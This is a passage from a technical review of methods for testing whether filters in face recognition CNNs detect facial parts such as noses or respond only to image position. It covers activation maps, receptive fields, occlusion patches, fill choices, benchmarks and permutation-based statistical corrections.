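| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 1.00 |
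| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.50 |

With *q* at 0.5%, no filter can reach the 0.04 cut-off for a part that covers more than 12.5% of the image, even if all its activity falls on the part. With *q* at 10%, random activity passes the cut-off for any part that covers more than about 6%. A single cut-off is therefore not equally strict for an eye and a cheek, because they differ in size.

Coarse maps increase the advantage of large parts, such as the cheeks in Teotia and colleagues' results. One cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 2% of the crop, so even a single-cell response extends beyond a part that covers 1%.

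The formula also helps interpret the scores of Lin and colleagues, who marked the strongest 10% of each map. Their ordinary VGG19 averaged 0.042, about what random activity would score for a part covering 7% of the image. They also kept the best score from seven regions, which raises the score expected by chance. Their VGG13 averaged 0.164, and random activity can't score above 0.10 for any single region. That network's filters probably favoured certain areas, but the score doesn't show whether they responded to the facial features there.

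### How position reaches a filter

A convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, but it can still respond to location because of the image's edges. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) placed identical patches in the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a network with a single 5 by 5 filter to tell the two positions apart. The network classified the positions perfectly, even though it used only the highest value in the feature map, which should have discarded all information about location. A filter can learn to place its response to one side of the patch, so that near one edge the response falls outside the image and disappears.

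In deeper networks this effect reaches far from the edge. Kayhan and van Gemert put small photographs in opposite corners of a black square, then added a progressively wider black border around it. A network with receptive fields 33 pixels wide could distinguish the corners only when they were close to the edge of the image, but ResNet-18, a medium-sized network, could still do so with a border of 128 pixels. An effect with that range could reach all of a 112-pixel face crop, where no point is more than 56 pixels from an edge.

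Filters trained on ordinary photographs and then frozen worked further from the edge than random filters did, so networks seem to acquire some of this ability without being trained on positions. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that the usual border of zeros gives a network more information about position than other common kinds of padding. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that networks encode position channel by channel, where each channel is the output of one filter.

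These experiments show that location filters are possible, but they don't show how many exist in face recognition networks. Filters that respond to a mixture of location and content are probably more common than pure location filters. In aligned training crops, nearly every nose is both "a bright ridge between two shadows" and "a bright ridge in the middle of the picture", so training does little to make a network distinguish the two.

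### The place of a response and its source

Enlarged maps can be misleading even when a filter responds to facial content. With bilinear interpolation, the highest point of an enlarged 7 by 7 map always lies at one of 49 points spaced 16 pixels apart, so a nose could move several pixels without moving the peak.

Ordinary image resizing puts the anchor points at the centres of 49 equal tiles instead of the centres of the receptive fields. In a network with the usual padding, this shifts the whole map by nearly half the width of an eye.

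In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) found the same problem in networks that explain a decision by comparing parts of an image with stored examples. They argue that smooth, enlarged maps lead non-experts to believe that the method has estimated each pixel's importance.

They also question the assumption that a cell's place in the map matches a place in the image. Suppose a network swapped the rows and columns of its last map just before averaging it. The average and the network's answers would stay the same, but a response to something at the top right would appear at the bottom left. Real face networks don't do this, but the example shows that a network can recognize faces well without an accurate map.

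The more common difficulty is that a cell in the filter's activation map can respond to parts of the image far from its own position. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives theoretical receptive field widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, in the versions used for object recognition. All are wider than a face crop, but the effective receptive field, the area that appreciably influences the cell, is usually much smaller.

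To measure the effective field, Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at one cell of the last map and to 0 at the others, then propagated it back to the pixels. The result at each pixel shows how much a tiny change there would change the cell's value. One of their networks was trained to label street scenes, but it shrinks its input by a factor of 16, like the face network described earlier. Its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while its effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 afterwards.

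An effective field of that size would still cover most of a face crop. Suppose a pixel's influence follows a bell curve and falls to about 5% of its central value at the edge of the 150-pixel field. For a cell centred on the tip of the nose, a pixel at the centre of an eye, 27 pixels away, would then have about two-thirds as much influence as one at the tip. Face recognition networks may have smaller fields, and Luo and colleagues found that the effective field of a small image classifier didn't fill even a 32-pixel image. The same measurement, averaged over many faces, would show how much a filter's response depends on pixels outside the nose.

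Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this directly on photographs of birds. They used ProtoPNet, a network of the kind Carmichael and colleagues criticised. It compares each cell of its last map with stored prototypes of bird parts. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest response and drew a box around the strongest 10% of its enlarged map. They then changed only pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps chosen to weaken the response.

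The response fell by 23.7% on average, but it would have stayed the same if it had come entirely from inside the box. It fell by only 7.0% when they built ProtoPNet on VGG16 instead of a ResNet, which they suggest is because VGG16 has smaller receptive fields. In TesNet, which measures similarity to its prototypes differently, it fell by 3.4%. The size of the problem varies widely between networks, so a researcher has to measure it for each one.

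Sacha and colleagues searched for harmful changes, so ordinary background variation would probably have less effect. A prototype also draws on many filters. Still, the experiment shows that activity over a beak or a nose may depend partly on pixels elsewhere.

### Tests that separate place from content

A filter's activity over the nose has at least three possible explanations. A location filter responds to a fixed place in the image. A layout filter responds to the area below and between two eyes, whether or not it contains a nose. A nose detector responds to the nose itself. The table shows how a pure example of each type should behave.

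| Test | Location filter | Layout filter | Nose detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift the whole face by 16 pixels | Peak stays | Peak moves with the face | Peak moves with the face |
| Move only the nose | Peak stays | Peak stays | Peak follows the nose |
| Replace the nose with plain skin | Little change | Little change | Response falls sharply |
| Swap the nose and one eye | Peak stays | Response weakens or moves | Peak moves to the nose's new place |
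| Show the nose alone, off-centre | Peak stays in its usual place | Little response | Peak is on the nose |
| Use unaligned and profile faces | Peak stays | Peak follows the eyes, or weakens in profile | Peak follows the nose |

Shifting the whole face is the easiest of these tests, because it needs only a new crop from a wider photograph. The shift should be a whole number of cells, because with a shift of 8 pixels even a perfect detector might split its response between two cells. The distance the peak moves divided by the distance the nose moves is 1 for a nose detector and 0 for a location filter.

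An average of 0.5 could mean that the peak follows the nose in half the faces and stays in place in the rest. The strength of the response matters too, since the response of a filter that depends on both a nose and a central position may follow the nose but weaken as the nose moves away from the center.

A layout filter also passes this test, so the researcher has to either move the nose alone and fill the gap with skin, or rearrange the parts. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026), a study of how vision models respond to face-like patterns in objects, includes a scrambling test for whole faces that cuts each face-like region into an 8 by 8 grid and shuffles the tiles. This preserves the colours and fine texture but breaks up the arrangement.

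On a 112-pixel crop, those tiles would be 14 pixels wide, narrower than an eye. Shuffling them would destroy the parts along with the layout, so a nose detector and a layout filter would both stop responding. To tell the two apart, the researcher should cut around whole parts and swap them.

The study's other controls are easier to adapt. One replaces the region with its average colour, and another replaces it with a patch from elsewhere in the same photograph, so the lighting and camera match. To test a nose filter, researchers could paint over the nose in its average colour, which removes all structure, or replace it with a patch of forehead, which keeps real skin texture.

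Another check, which needs no editing, uses the same region as the prediction for every face. This region consists of the pixels where the filter is active most often across all faces, with enough of them to cover a fraction *q* of the image. If the filter's maps overlap the nose no better than this fixed region does, they provide no evidence that the filter follows individual noses. Comparing each map with another person's nose region, as in a permutation test, serves a similar purpose.

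This comparison works only if noses vary in position. On tightly aligned crops, a perfect nose detector would do no better than the fixed region, because the nose is always in the same place. Suppose that in a less tightly aligned collection, the fixed region falls inside the nose in half the images and misses it in the others. With *p* at 0.10 and *q* at 0.005, the fixed region would score about 0.024, while a detector whose active area was always inside the nose would score 0.05. With only aligned crops, a researcher can't separate the two explanations by improving the overlap score.

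### Unusual images and turned heads

One could object that these tests are unfair to part detectors, because a network trained on aligned crops has rarely processed a nose near the edge of the image and has never processed a face with its nose and eye swapped. Early layers may respond to such images with unfamiliar patterns that weaken the response of a real nose filter in a later layer. In the bird experiment, changes outside the box reduced ProtoPNet's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%, so even small edits away from the highlighted part can disturb a network.

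The objection applies mainly to negative results. If a filter's peak response follows the nose to a new place in an edited image, the image's strangeness does little to explain the shift. If the response disappears, the researcher can't tell whether the filter depended on the nose's position or the editing disrupted the response.

As a control, the researcher can cut out the nose and paste it back in the same place, which shows the effect of the editing itself. Moving the mouth by the same distance shows whether displacing another part also weakens the response. The researcher should also check that the network still recognises the person after a shift. Unaligned and profile photographs don't need these edits, but a turned head changes the nose's appearance as well as its position.

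Warping responses onto a standard frontal face corrects for pose, but it doesn't remove the effect of position when all the faces are already frontal and aligned. A location filter's peak would land on the nose of such faces both before and after warping. Yin and colleagues warped their filters' peaks in this way, and John and colleagues describe a similar step for maps made by covering parts of the face.

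Warping is a useful test when the heads are turned by different amounts. The peaks of a nose detector should be scattered in the original images, because the nose moves, and close together after warping. A location filter should show the opposite pattern. A researcher could therefore compare the standard deviation of the peaks before and after warping. Yin and colleagues report 25.7 pixels for their ordinary network and 12.9 for their modified one, but both figures are for warped peaks, so they don't provide this comparison.

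### What studies of face networks have tested

Yin and colleagues came closest to distinguishing filters that detect a facial part from filters that respond to a position in the image. Their heat maps stay on the same part as the head turns, which wouldn't happen if the filters responded only to position. The researchers also covered parts of the face, but they didn't shift faces within the crop, rearrange facial parts or show a part alone. Lin and colleagues used unaligned faces, which weakens the link between a facial part and its position in the image, but they didn't compare their scores with those of a fixed region.

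Raman and Hosoya could have used their cartoon faces, whose parts moved independently, to test whether activity peaks follow the nose, but they recorded responses only at fixed cells.

Teotia and colleagues did not run a shift or scrambling test, and their eyeglasses experiment suggests that their labels identify regions more reliably than features. As eyeglasses became more predictive of gender in the training images, the number of filters for the eye region rose and the number for the cheeks fell.

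However, the number of filters labelled "eyeglasses" stayed close to the balanced network's count until every man and no woman wore eyeglasses, when it more than tripled. Teotia and colleagues take the shift between regions as a hint that filters may distinguish areas of the face but not the individual features within them. Layout filters would fit that description, as would location filters that respond most strongly near the eyes.

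## Does covering a facial region show what a filter depends on?

Another way to test whether a filter depends on the nose is to cover the nose and measure how much the filter's response changes. This method, occlusion analysis, has an advantage over mapping activity because if two images differ only in the pixels over the nose, those pixels must cause any change in the response. But the covering replaces the nose with something else, which could itself change the response.

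### From a grey square to a score for each filter

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and ran an object recognition network again at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct answer and the total activity in the feature map of the last convolutional layer that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. With a picture of a Pomeranian, both fell when the square covered the dog's face.

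In the other two examples, the filter and the network's answer depended on different parts of the photograph. In one, the filter responded to the writing on a car, while the network's answer depended more on the wheel. In the other, the filter responded to faces, but the correct answer depended on a dog.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used the same idea in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* to find the area of a photograph that drives each unit. They covered 11 by 11 pixels at a time with a random patch and moved the patch in steps of 3 pixels, making about 5,000 covered copies of each photograph. In the last pooling layer of their scene recognition network, the area that drove a unit was about 72 pixels wide on average, while the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide.

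For a facial part, a researcher can cover the whole part at once and average over many faces. If *f* is the filter's response, *xᵢ* is one of *N* faces and *xᵢ*′ is the same face with region *R* covered, the effect of covering *R* is

D(*R*) = (1/*N*) Σ |*f*(*xᵢ*) − *f*(*xᵢ*′)|.

D uses the absolute value of each change, so it also works for filters that respond less when a feature is present. But it doesn't show whether the changes go in the same direction. If covering the nose raises the response by 0.2 on half the faces and lowers it by 0.2 on the other half, D is 0.2 but the average with signs is 0, so both numbers are worth reporting.

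A feature map has many values, so the researcher also has to choose *f*. Zeiler and Fergus used the total. An algorithm in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) instead adds up the absolute differences between corresponding cells of the two maps. Suppose that covering the nose moves a response of 5 from one cell to the next. The total and the highest value stay the same, but the sum of the differences is 10, so this measure detects when a response moves as well as when it disappears.

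### Comparing the nose with other regions

A large D for the nose doesn't show that the filter depends on the nose in particular, because covering any part of the face might have a similar effect. A selectivity index divides the effect of covering the target part by the effect of covering an equal area elsewhere:

S = D(target) / D(elsewhere).

A hypothetical filter has a response of 1 to an ordinary face. Covering the nose with a patch lowers the response by 0.30, and covering the cheek with an equal patch lowers it by 0.25. The index is 0.30/0.25, or 1.2, so the filter is barely selective, although the nose result alone would suggest a nose detector. If the cheek patch had lowered the response by only 0.03, the index would have been 10.

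The index depends on which other regions the researcher covers. Suppose the same filter's response drops by 0.25 when the mouth or one eye is covered, but by only 0.05 for the forehead or chin. These four drops average 0.15, which gives an index of 2, even though covering the mouth has nearly as much effect as covering the nose. Comparing the nose with each region separately would avoid this problem. The index is also unreliable when both effects are tiny, because drops of 0.003 and 0.001 give the same index of 3 as drops of 0.30 and 0.10.

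A filter's index could also depend on whose faces are used. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues covered parts of faces, the similarity between templates fell more for women than for men in almost every condition. With 1% of the image covered, it fell by 0.116 for women and 0.080 for men in one VGG-16 network. These figures are for whole templates, but if individual filters differ in the same way, an index measured on photographs of men may not apply to women.

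### What the patch adds

Covering a region with black removes what was there and adds a black shape with sharp edges. The edge filter described earlier, with −1 down its left column and 1 down its right, can respond much more strongly to these edges than to those in the face. Where lit skin with a value of 180 meets shaded skin with a value of 150 at the side of the nose, the filter gives 3 × 180 − 3 × 150 = 90. At the right-hand border of a black patch on the lit skin, it gives 3 × 180 − 0 = 540. The patch has replaced a faint edge with one six times as strong, and every later layer receives the result.

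In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how such patches affect an object recognition network. As they blacked out more squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a ResNet-50 increasingly gave answers such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which describe the pattern of squares better than the photograph. Its answers often changed even when the squares covered the least important parts of the image first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new answers mostly had little to do with what the photograph showed.

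Jain and colleagues also used a popular method to rank image regions by importance, repeating it with eight different fill colours. For the ResNet, the rankings from any two colours agreed little better than random rankings would. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes the problem as still common, with importance scores that can vary drastically depending on what replaces the covered region, and explanations that often reflect the covering rather than how the model works.

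A face recognition network can't output the label "crossword puzzle", but its filters still respond to edges, so a patch's edges could make a selective filter look unselective. Suppose that any black patch lowers a filter's response by 0.20, and that losing the nose lowers it by another 0.10 and losing the cheek by another 0.05. If these effects add up, the measured drops are 0.30 for the nose and 0.25 for the cheek, as in the earlier example, but the filter depends twice as much on the nose as on the cheek. An index near 1 may therefore reflect the effect of the patch more than the filter's selectivity.

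In experiments by Jain and colleagues, a ResNet retrained on images with half their squares missing changed its answers much less often. Retraining suits someone building a new network, but it doesn't help to test an existing filter, because it changes the filters. Networks already trained on covered faces, such as Yin and colleagues', should be less sensitive to the patch itself.

### Size, shape and position

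The patches being compared should have the same area, because larger patches generally remove more and disturb more. They should also have the same shape, because much of the disturbance may come from the patches' edges, and patches of equal area can have borders of different lengths. A strip of 8 by 50 pixels, suitable for covering a pair of eyebrows, has about half the area of a 28 by 28 square (400 pixels versus 784) but a slightly longer border (116 pixels versus 112).

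The position of the covered region also affects the result, because pixels near the middle of the crop tend to influence the output more than pixels near the edge. Covering the nose may have a larger effect than covering the jaw for that reason alone.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, studied this influence in face recognition networks without using patches. They changed a photograph in up to 500 small steps, each chosen to bring the activity at one cell of the last 7 by 7 map closer to zero, then checked which pixels had changed most. In the shallowest of three networks, these pixels were near the cell's position in the image. In the two deeper networks, cells in the top row depended largely on the centre of the face. Although the evidence is a set of pictures made from one profile face, and each cell's activity combined all the filters in the layer, it supports the earlier point that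 the nose can affect activity elsewhere on the map.

The same procedure could target a single filter. It would search for the small changes that most reduce the filter's response. This avoids adding a black shape to the image, but the changes needn't look like the removal of a nose. The procedure is therefore better for finding which pixels a filter is sensitive to than what the filter detects there.

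### Parts and the distances between them

Covering a nose also hides its distance from the mouth and each eye. This matters because Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, found that networks respond to the arrangement of a face as well as to its parts.

The researchers edited photographs of 48 women in two ways. They changed the parts by replacing the eyes or mouth with another woman's, and they changed the arrangement by moving the eyes closer together or further apart, or the mouth up or down. They then compared the templates of opposite versions of each face, such as the high-mouth and low-mouth versions, and measured the difference as 1 minus the cosine similarity.

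Changing the distances altered the templates more than swapping the parts did, and moving the mouth had the greatest effect. This was true of two networks with very different designs. Across all 192 pairs of edited faces, the differences in one network correlated with those in the other at 0.92.

However, Strehle and colleagues acknowledge that changing the distances altered more of the image than swapping the parts did. They had adjusted the distances until the change was just noticeable, with no fixed limit. To check whether this explained the result, they made the same comparison on the raw pixels. The swapped parts produced about the same difference in the templates as in the pixels, while the changed distances produced a larger difference in the templates. The networks therefore seem to amplify information about distances.

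This check is useful but not conclusive, because pixel difference is a poor measure of how much a face has changed. Replacing a mouth with a similar one may alter as many pixels as moving it, but hardly change the person's appearance. The results clearly show that distances affect the template. Whether distances matter more than parts is less clear, and the results don't show which filters carry the information.

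The effect of covering a part on a single filter is ambiguous, because the filter might respond to the distance between parts. A filter that responds to the gap between the nose and the mouth would lose its response if a patch covered the nose, just as a nose detector would. It would also lose its response if a patch covered the mouth, so it would have a low selectivity index, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it responds to nothing in particular. Moving the mouth and leaving the nose alone would help to identify the gap filter, because a nose detector's response should hardly change.

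### Rankings for a whole network

Many occlusion studies measure how well the network recognises people rather than how one filter responds. A 2024 study trained a 101-layer ResNet to identify 512 people and then set the pixels of one facial feature at a time to zero. Accuracy fell most when the mask covered the eyebrows, followed by the eyes, the mouth and the nose. The eyebrow mask covered only 400 pixels, while the others covered 800 each. Masks of the same shapes and sizes in random places lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, compared with 33 for the eyes and 21 for the mouth.

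The random masks are a good control for the amount of covering, but they could fall anywhere in the image, including the background, so they don't show the effect of a dark bar near the middle of a face. This is a particular concern for the eyebrows, because masking them completely did the most harm, while even heavy blurring did less harm than blurring the other features. The researchers suggest that the network needs the rough location of the eyebrows, which blurring preserves. Alternatively, the network may not need the detail of the eyebrows but may respond badly to a dark bar above the eyes. Filling the area with skin would help to separate these explanations.

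Even if the ranking is right for this network, it doesn't show what any one filter detects, because accuracy depends on all the filters and how the network combines them. A network could have a perfect nose detector and still lose little accuracy when the nose is covered, because other filters respond to the eyes and eyebrows. It could also depend heavily on eyebrows without having an eyebrow detector, if many filters together represented them. A filter and its network can also depend on different regions, as in Zeiler and Fergus's photograph, where the filter responded to the faces but the network's answer depended on the dog.

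The 2024 study also compared masking with heat maps of the regions that contributed to the network's answer. Masking the eyebrows harmed performance the most, yet the eyebrows received the least weight in the heat maps. The two methods can disagree about a region even within one network, so neither is a safe substitute for the other.

### When parts can replace each other

Covering one part at a time can fail to show that a filter depends on either of two parts. Suppose a filter responds to eyes, and its map has a peak of 0.8 over each one. If *f* is the highest value in the map, covering either eye alone leaves *f* at 0.8 because the peak over the other eye remains. Only covering both eyes shows that the filter depends on them. If *f* is the total of the map's values, covering one eye halves it, so the total is safer for parts that come in pairs.

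The opposite can happen with a filter that needs two parts together. If its response is 0.8 only when both a nose and a mouth are present, covering either part removes the whole response. The separate drops add up to 1.6, but covering both parts lowers the response by only 0.8. Covering two parts separately and then together shows whether they act independently, can replace each other or produce a response only when both are present.

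The 2024 masking study made this comparison for the whole network. Masking the eyes lowered accuracy by 33.1 percentage points, and masking the mouth lowered it by 21.4. Masking both lowered it by 68.2 points, more than the 54.5 that the separate losses add up to. The researchers took the extra loss as a sign that the network processes faces as wholes. They argued that the network's last step is linear, so the effects of independent features should add up.

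Accuracy counts right answers, and a right answer becomes wrong only when another person's score overtakes the correct person's. Suppose the correct person leads by 10 points, and covering either the eyes or the mouth reduces that lead by 6. The network still gives the right answer when a patch covers only one part, but not when patches cover both, even though the two reductions are independent. The same extra loss in accuracy could occur if the eyes and mouth can partly replace each other as evidence of identity. Measuring a filter's response avoids the threshold between right and wrong answers, although a network that sets negative responses to zero can create a similar effect.

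Covering every combination of many parts would take too long, so researchers can cover random combinations instead. In *Using Psychophysical Methods to Understand Mechanisms of Face Identification* (2018), Xu, Garrod and colleagues used Bubbles, a technique from research on human vision that shows the face only through randomly placed soft-edged holes. They varied the number of holes from 200 to 2,000 and ran 12,000 trials at each setting. They placed the holes separately in five versions of the face, from the finest detail to the coarsest shapes. For each pixel, they calculated how much its visibility revealed about whether the network would recognise the face.

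The pixels that mattered were on the eyebrows and nose at a fairly fine level of detail, and covered most of the face at the coarsest levels. Like the masking study, this result describes the whole network, but a researcher could study a single filter by measuring its response instead of whether the network recognizes the face correctly. Xu and colleagues planned to apply the technique to layers and units.

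### Choosing what to put in the gap

Whatever replaces the covered part of an image can itself affect a network's answer. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, covered random pixels in photographs by deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with the average colour. All three methods could change an object recognition network's answer while most of the picture was still visible. This undermines a common test of maps that rank pixels by importance, which is to cover the highest-ranked pixels and see whether the answer changes. With deletion, the test often couldn't distinguish real maps from random ones in any of the four networks they tested.

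Sources disagree about whether to hide a region by blurring it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, recommends blurring and inpainting, in which a program draws a plausible replacement for the missing area. Zhang and Günther object that blurring may not remove the information, because modern networks can handle very blurred images. Both can be right, because the effect depends on the amount of blur. Xu and colleagues' network still recognised 97% of faces when they removed only the finest level of detail from the whole face, but 16% when they removed the next level too.

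The best fill also depends on whether the question is about noses in general or a particular kind of nose. A black patch or a patch of skin removes the nose entirely, while another person's nose replaces it with a different one. A filter that responded equally to every nose would stop responding if skin replaced the nose, but its response would hardly change if another nose did. A filter for hooked noses would respond to the new nose only if it was hooked.

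| Fill | What a change in the response suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | The filter depends on something in the region, or reacts to the patch | Adds strong edges and an unnatural shape |
| Random noise | The same | Adds many small edges |
| Blur | The filter depends on fine detail | Leaves coarse shape and shading |
| Inpainted skin | The filter depends on a part being there | A face without a nose is unusual in itself |
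| The same part from an average face | The filter depends on what is distinctive about this person's part | Can't reveal a filter that responds to all noses |
| Another person's part, pasted or inpainted | The filter depends on the part's shape, texture or colour | May change distances and leave a visible join |

The word "black" can be misleading too. Many networks rescale pixel values so that zero is in the middle of the range. Setting pixels to zero before this step makes them black, but doing so afterwards makes them grey.

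### Editing faces instead of covering them

Recent work increasingly uses image generators to make the replacement look natural. Cohen and colleagues used a generator to replace the most important pixels with content matching the network's second most likely answer, such as another kind of animal. They counted the test as successful only if the network switched to that answer, which excluded irrelevant answers caused by damage to the image. This separated real importance maps from random ones much better than the older fills did. However, the method worked only for objects the generator could draw well, and it required filling whole patches because the generator worked poorly on scattered single pixels.

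A generator also has its own biases. If it tends to draw small, straight noses, a filter may respond to those features rather than to the loss of the original nose. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which tests how 19 AI models describe scenes after an object disappears, addresses this problem by repeating the whole experiment with a second generator of a very different type, and the main results held. The same check would suit face filters, since two unrelated generators are unlikely to share the same biases.

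Generators can also alter the distances between features. *AlignFace* (2026), a study of how people judge facial similarity, edited 20 facial attributes, including individual features and the spacing between them. Each edit changed 3 to 15 attributes by random amounts. With enough such faces, a researcher could use regression to estimate how strongly a filter responds to each attribute while the others vary. However, an edit meant to widen the nose might also lighten the skin, so the researcher would need to measure the attributes in the finished image rather than rely on the instructions given to the generator. FaceMINT's edits of beards and glasses had a similar problem because they changed much more of the template than the intended feature.

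Computer-generated 3D faces offer tighter control. Xu and colleagues built 2,000 faces by combining 500 head shapes with two sexes and two ethnic groups, then varied age, expression, head angle and lighting to make 25 million images. The program draws each face from a list of settings, so it can change one setting without altering the others, and with no patch or seam in the image. They varied the shape of the face as a whole, so a test of nose filters would need a 3D face model whose nose could change separately.

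The disadvantage is that rendered faces are less realistic than photographs. Xu and colleagues trained their network on the same kind of images that they used to test it, and it recognised 99% of the faces, but a network trained on photographs might treat the skin or lighting of a rendered face as unusual. If a filter responds to a nose in both rendered faces and edited photographs, the result is much less likely to come from flaws in either kind of image.

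### Tests with a known answer

An occlusion test can give a clear result and still be wrong, so researchers need test cases where they already know which region matters. *Found in Translation* (2025), a study of face verification, created such cases by pasting one person's eyes, or half of their face, onto a photograph of someone else. A method that explains similarity should highlight the pasted region when the edited photograph is compared with one of the person that region came from.

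In 2020, Williford, May and Byrne turned this idea into a benchmark in *Explainable Face Recognition*. They used 561 photographs of 95 people and changed one of eight regions, such as the nose, mouth or eyebrows, by inpainting. Each test has three images: a photograph of a person, a second photograph of the same person, and a copy of the second with one region changed. The second photograph and its copy are identical outside that region, so any difference in the network's response to them must come from the region.

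Most of the edits were too subtle for the networks to classify the original and edited faces as different people, so Williford and colleagues kept only the tests where the network did. For their ResNet-101, this left 543 of 3,648 tests, or about 15%.

The benchmark scores each method on the pixels that the method marks as important. It replaces those pixels in the original photograph with pixels from an edited version, then checks whether the network now identifies the edited person. It compares methods at a fixed false alarm rate, which is the share of unedited pixels they wrongly mark. Replacing pixels is a fairer test than measuring overlap with the edited region, because not every pixel in that region affects identity.

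The table compares two of the methods on the ResNet-101. DISE covers small areas with a blurred copy of the image and measures the effect on the comparison. Subtree EBP finds the network units that most affect the comparison and traces their activity back to the pixels. Each figure is the percentage of tests in which replacing the pixels changed the identity.

| Edited region | DISE, 1% false alarms | DISE, 5% | Subtree EBP, 1% false alarms | Subtree EBP, 5% |
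|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 69.1 | 93.2 | 74.0 | 97.3 |
| Eyes | 62.7 | 93.1 | 50.3 | 93.1 |
| Eyebrows | 72.3 | 98.1 | 6.5 | 94.2 |
| All eight regions | 43.8 | 81.6 | 27.4 | 79.2 |

Covering did well, and Williford and colleagues found that a blurred fill worked better than a grey one. The covering method, DISE, and Subtree EBP, which traces activity back to pixels, differed most on the eyebrows at the stricter setting. Williford and colleagues conclude that Subtree EBP can't separate the eyebrows from the eyes because it can't locate a region more precisely than the network represents it. If so, this would be evidence against eyebrow detectors in that network. But tracing activity back to pixels also blurs its source, and the difference was much smaller in another network, LightCNN, where DISE scored 64.1 and Subtree EBP scored 48.9.

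The benchmark can show that only the nose differs between two photographs, but not whether a particular filter should respond to that difference. Its images would still be useful for testing filters, because a nose filter's response should change more when the nose differs than when the mouth does, and there is no black patch to confuse the result. One limitation is that the selection of tests favours edits to which the network as a whole is sensitive. A researcher studying one filter should also include the discarded edits, since a filter may respond to a change in the nose that doesn't alter the network's decision.

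### Checking maps of important pixels

Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, covered pixels to check a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing the credit among the units in each layer until it reaches the pixels. The researchers used it to make relevance maps for 20 versions of VGG-16 that classified faces by identity or gender. Half of the networks had first learned from photographs of objects and half from faces. When the researchers covered the pixels with the highest relevance, accuracy fell, and it approached chance as they covered more.

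A fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because random covering can also cause one. A better test used one network's map to choose which pixels to cover for another. In three of the four groups of networks, accuracy fell significantly less with a map from a network with the other kind of early training than with the network's own map, although both maps covered the same number of pixels. The maps therefore contained information about what each network used.

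Crawford and colleagues also found that the maps were stable when they repeated the later training from a different random start, or trained for gender instead of identity. The later training changed only the final layer, so networks with the same early training had identical convolutional filters. The stability of the maps therefore doesn't show that separately trained networks would develop the same filters.

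## How strong must the evidence be to rule out chance?

A researcher who tests enough filters will find some that look like nose detectors, even in a network that has none. Suppose the last convolutional layer has 512 filters and the researcher compares each with the 38 local concepts in Teotia and colleagues' Face Dictionary, for a total of 19,456 pairs. At the usual 5% significance level, one unrelated pair in 20 passes by chance, so the researcher should expect about 973 false hits.

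Reporting only the best label for each filter hides most of these comparisons. If the 38 labels were independent and each test had a 5% false-positive rate, a filter unrelated to all of them would still have an 86% chance (1 − 0.95³⁸) of matching at least one. If all 512 filters were unrelated to the labels, about 439 would get a false label. Real labels such as "pointy nose" and "wrinkled nose" overlap, so the true figure is probably lower. The cut-offs in Hierarchical Network Dissection don't solve the problem, because Teotia and colleagues based them on equal shares rather than a rate of false labels.

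The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. A single filter tested against 38 labels would need a p-value below 0.0013, and a search through the whole layer would need one below 0.0000026. The correction reliably limits false positives, but it is too strict when labels overlap because it counts nearly identical comparisons separately.

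### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how well a filter would score by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the faces, which breaks any link between the filter and the feature, and scores the filter again. Suppose three of six people have hooked noses, and a filter responds most strongly, on average, to those three. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, and only one consists of the filter's top three. The p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong without a real link, is therefore 1/20, or 0.05.

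With more people there are too many arrangements to list, so the researcher samples *N* shuffles and calculates

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *N*),

where *b* is the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. If 4 of 999 shuffles do, *p* is 0.005. The lowest possible value is 1/(1 + *N*), so reaching the Bonferroni level for the whole layer would take at least 389,119 shuffles.

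The shuffle should remove only the link between a filter's activations and the nose in each particular face. Swapping nose outlines between faces keeps each outline in a normal position for a nose, so a filter that responds only to that part of the image scores about as well after the shuffle as before. Scattering the outlines across the image would lower that filter's shuffled score, so it would easily pass as a nose detector.

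Shuffling can also correct for the number of tries. After each shuffle, the researcher recalculates the filter's scores for all 38 labels and keeps only the highest. These highest scores form the maximum-score null, and the filter's best score on the unshuffled data has to exceed 95% of them. Scores for overlapping labels rise and fall together in every shuffle, so the test doesn't count them as separate tries. For a claim about the best filter-label pair in the layer, the researcher keeps the highest of all 19,456 scores from each shuffle.

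If the scores were independent and followed bell curves, a filter tested against one label would need a score 1.6 standard deviations above its chance average. The best of 38 scores would need to be 3.0 standard deviations above, and the best of 19,456 about 4.6. Zhu and colleagues had no such comparison with chance for feature map 113. They could have made one by repeatedly shuffling the muscle-movement labels and recording the largest of the 256 distances each time.

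Scores such as intersection over union first need to be standardized for each label, by subtracting the mean of its shuffled scores and dividing by their standard deviation. The scores expected by chance depend on the size of the facial part. Without this step, most of the maximums would come from the parts that score highest by chance, which would make the test too strict for the others.

### Errors in a list of filters

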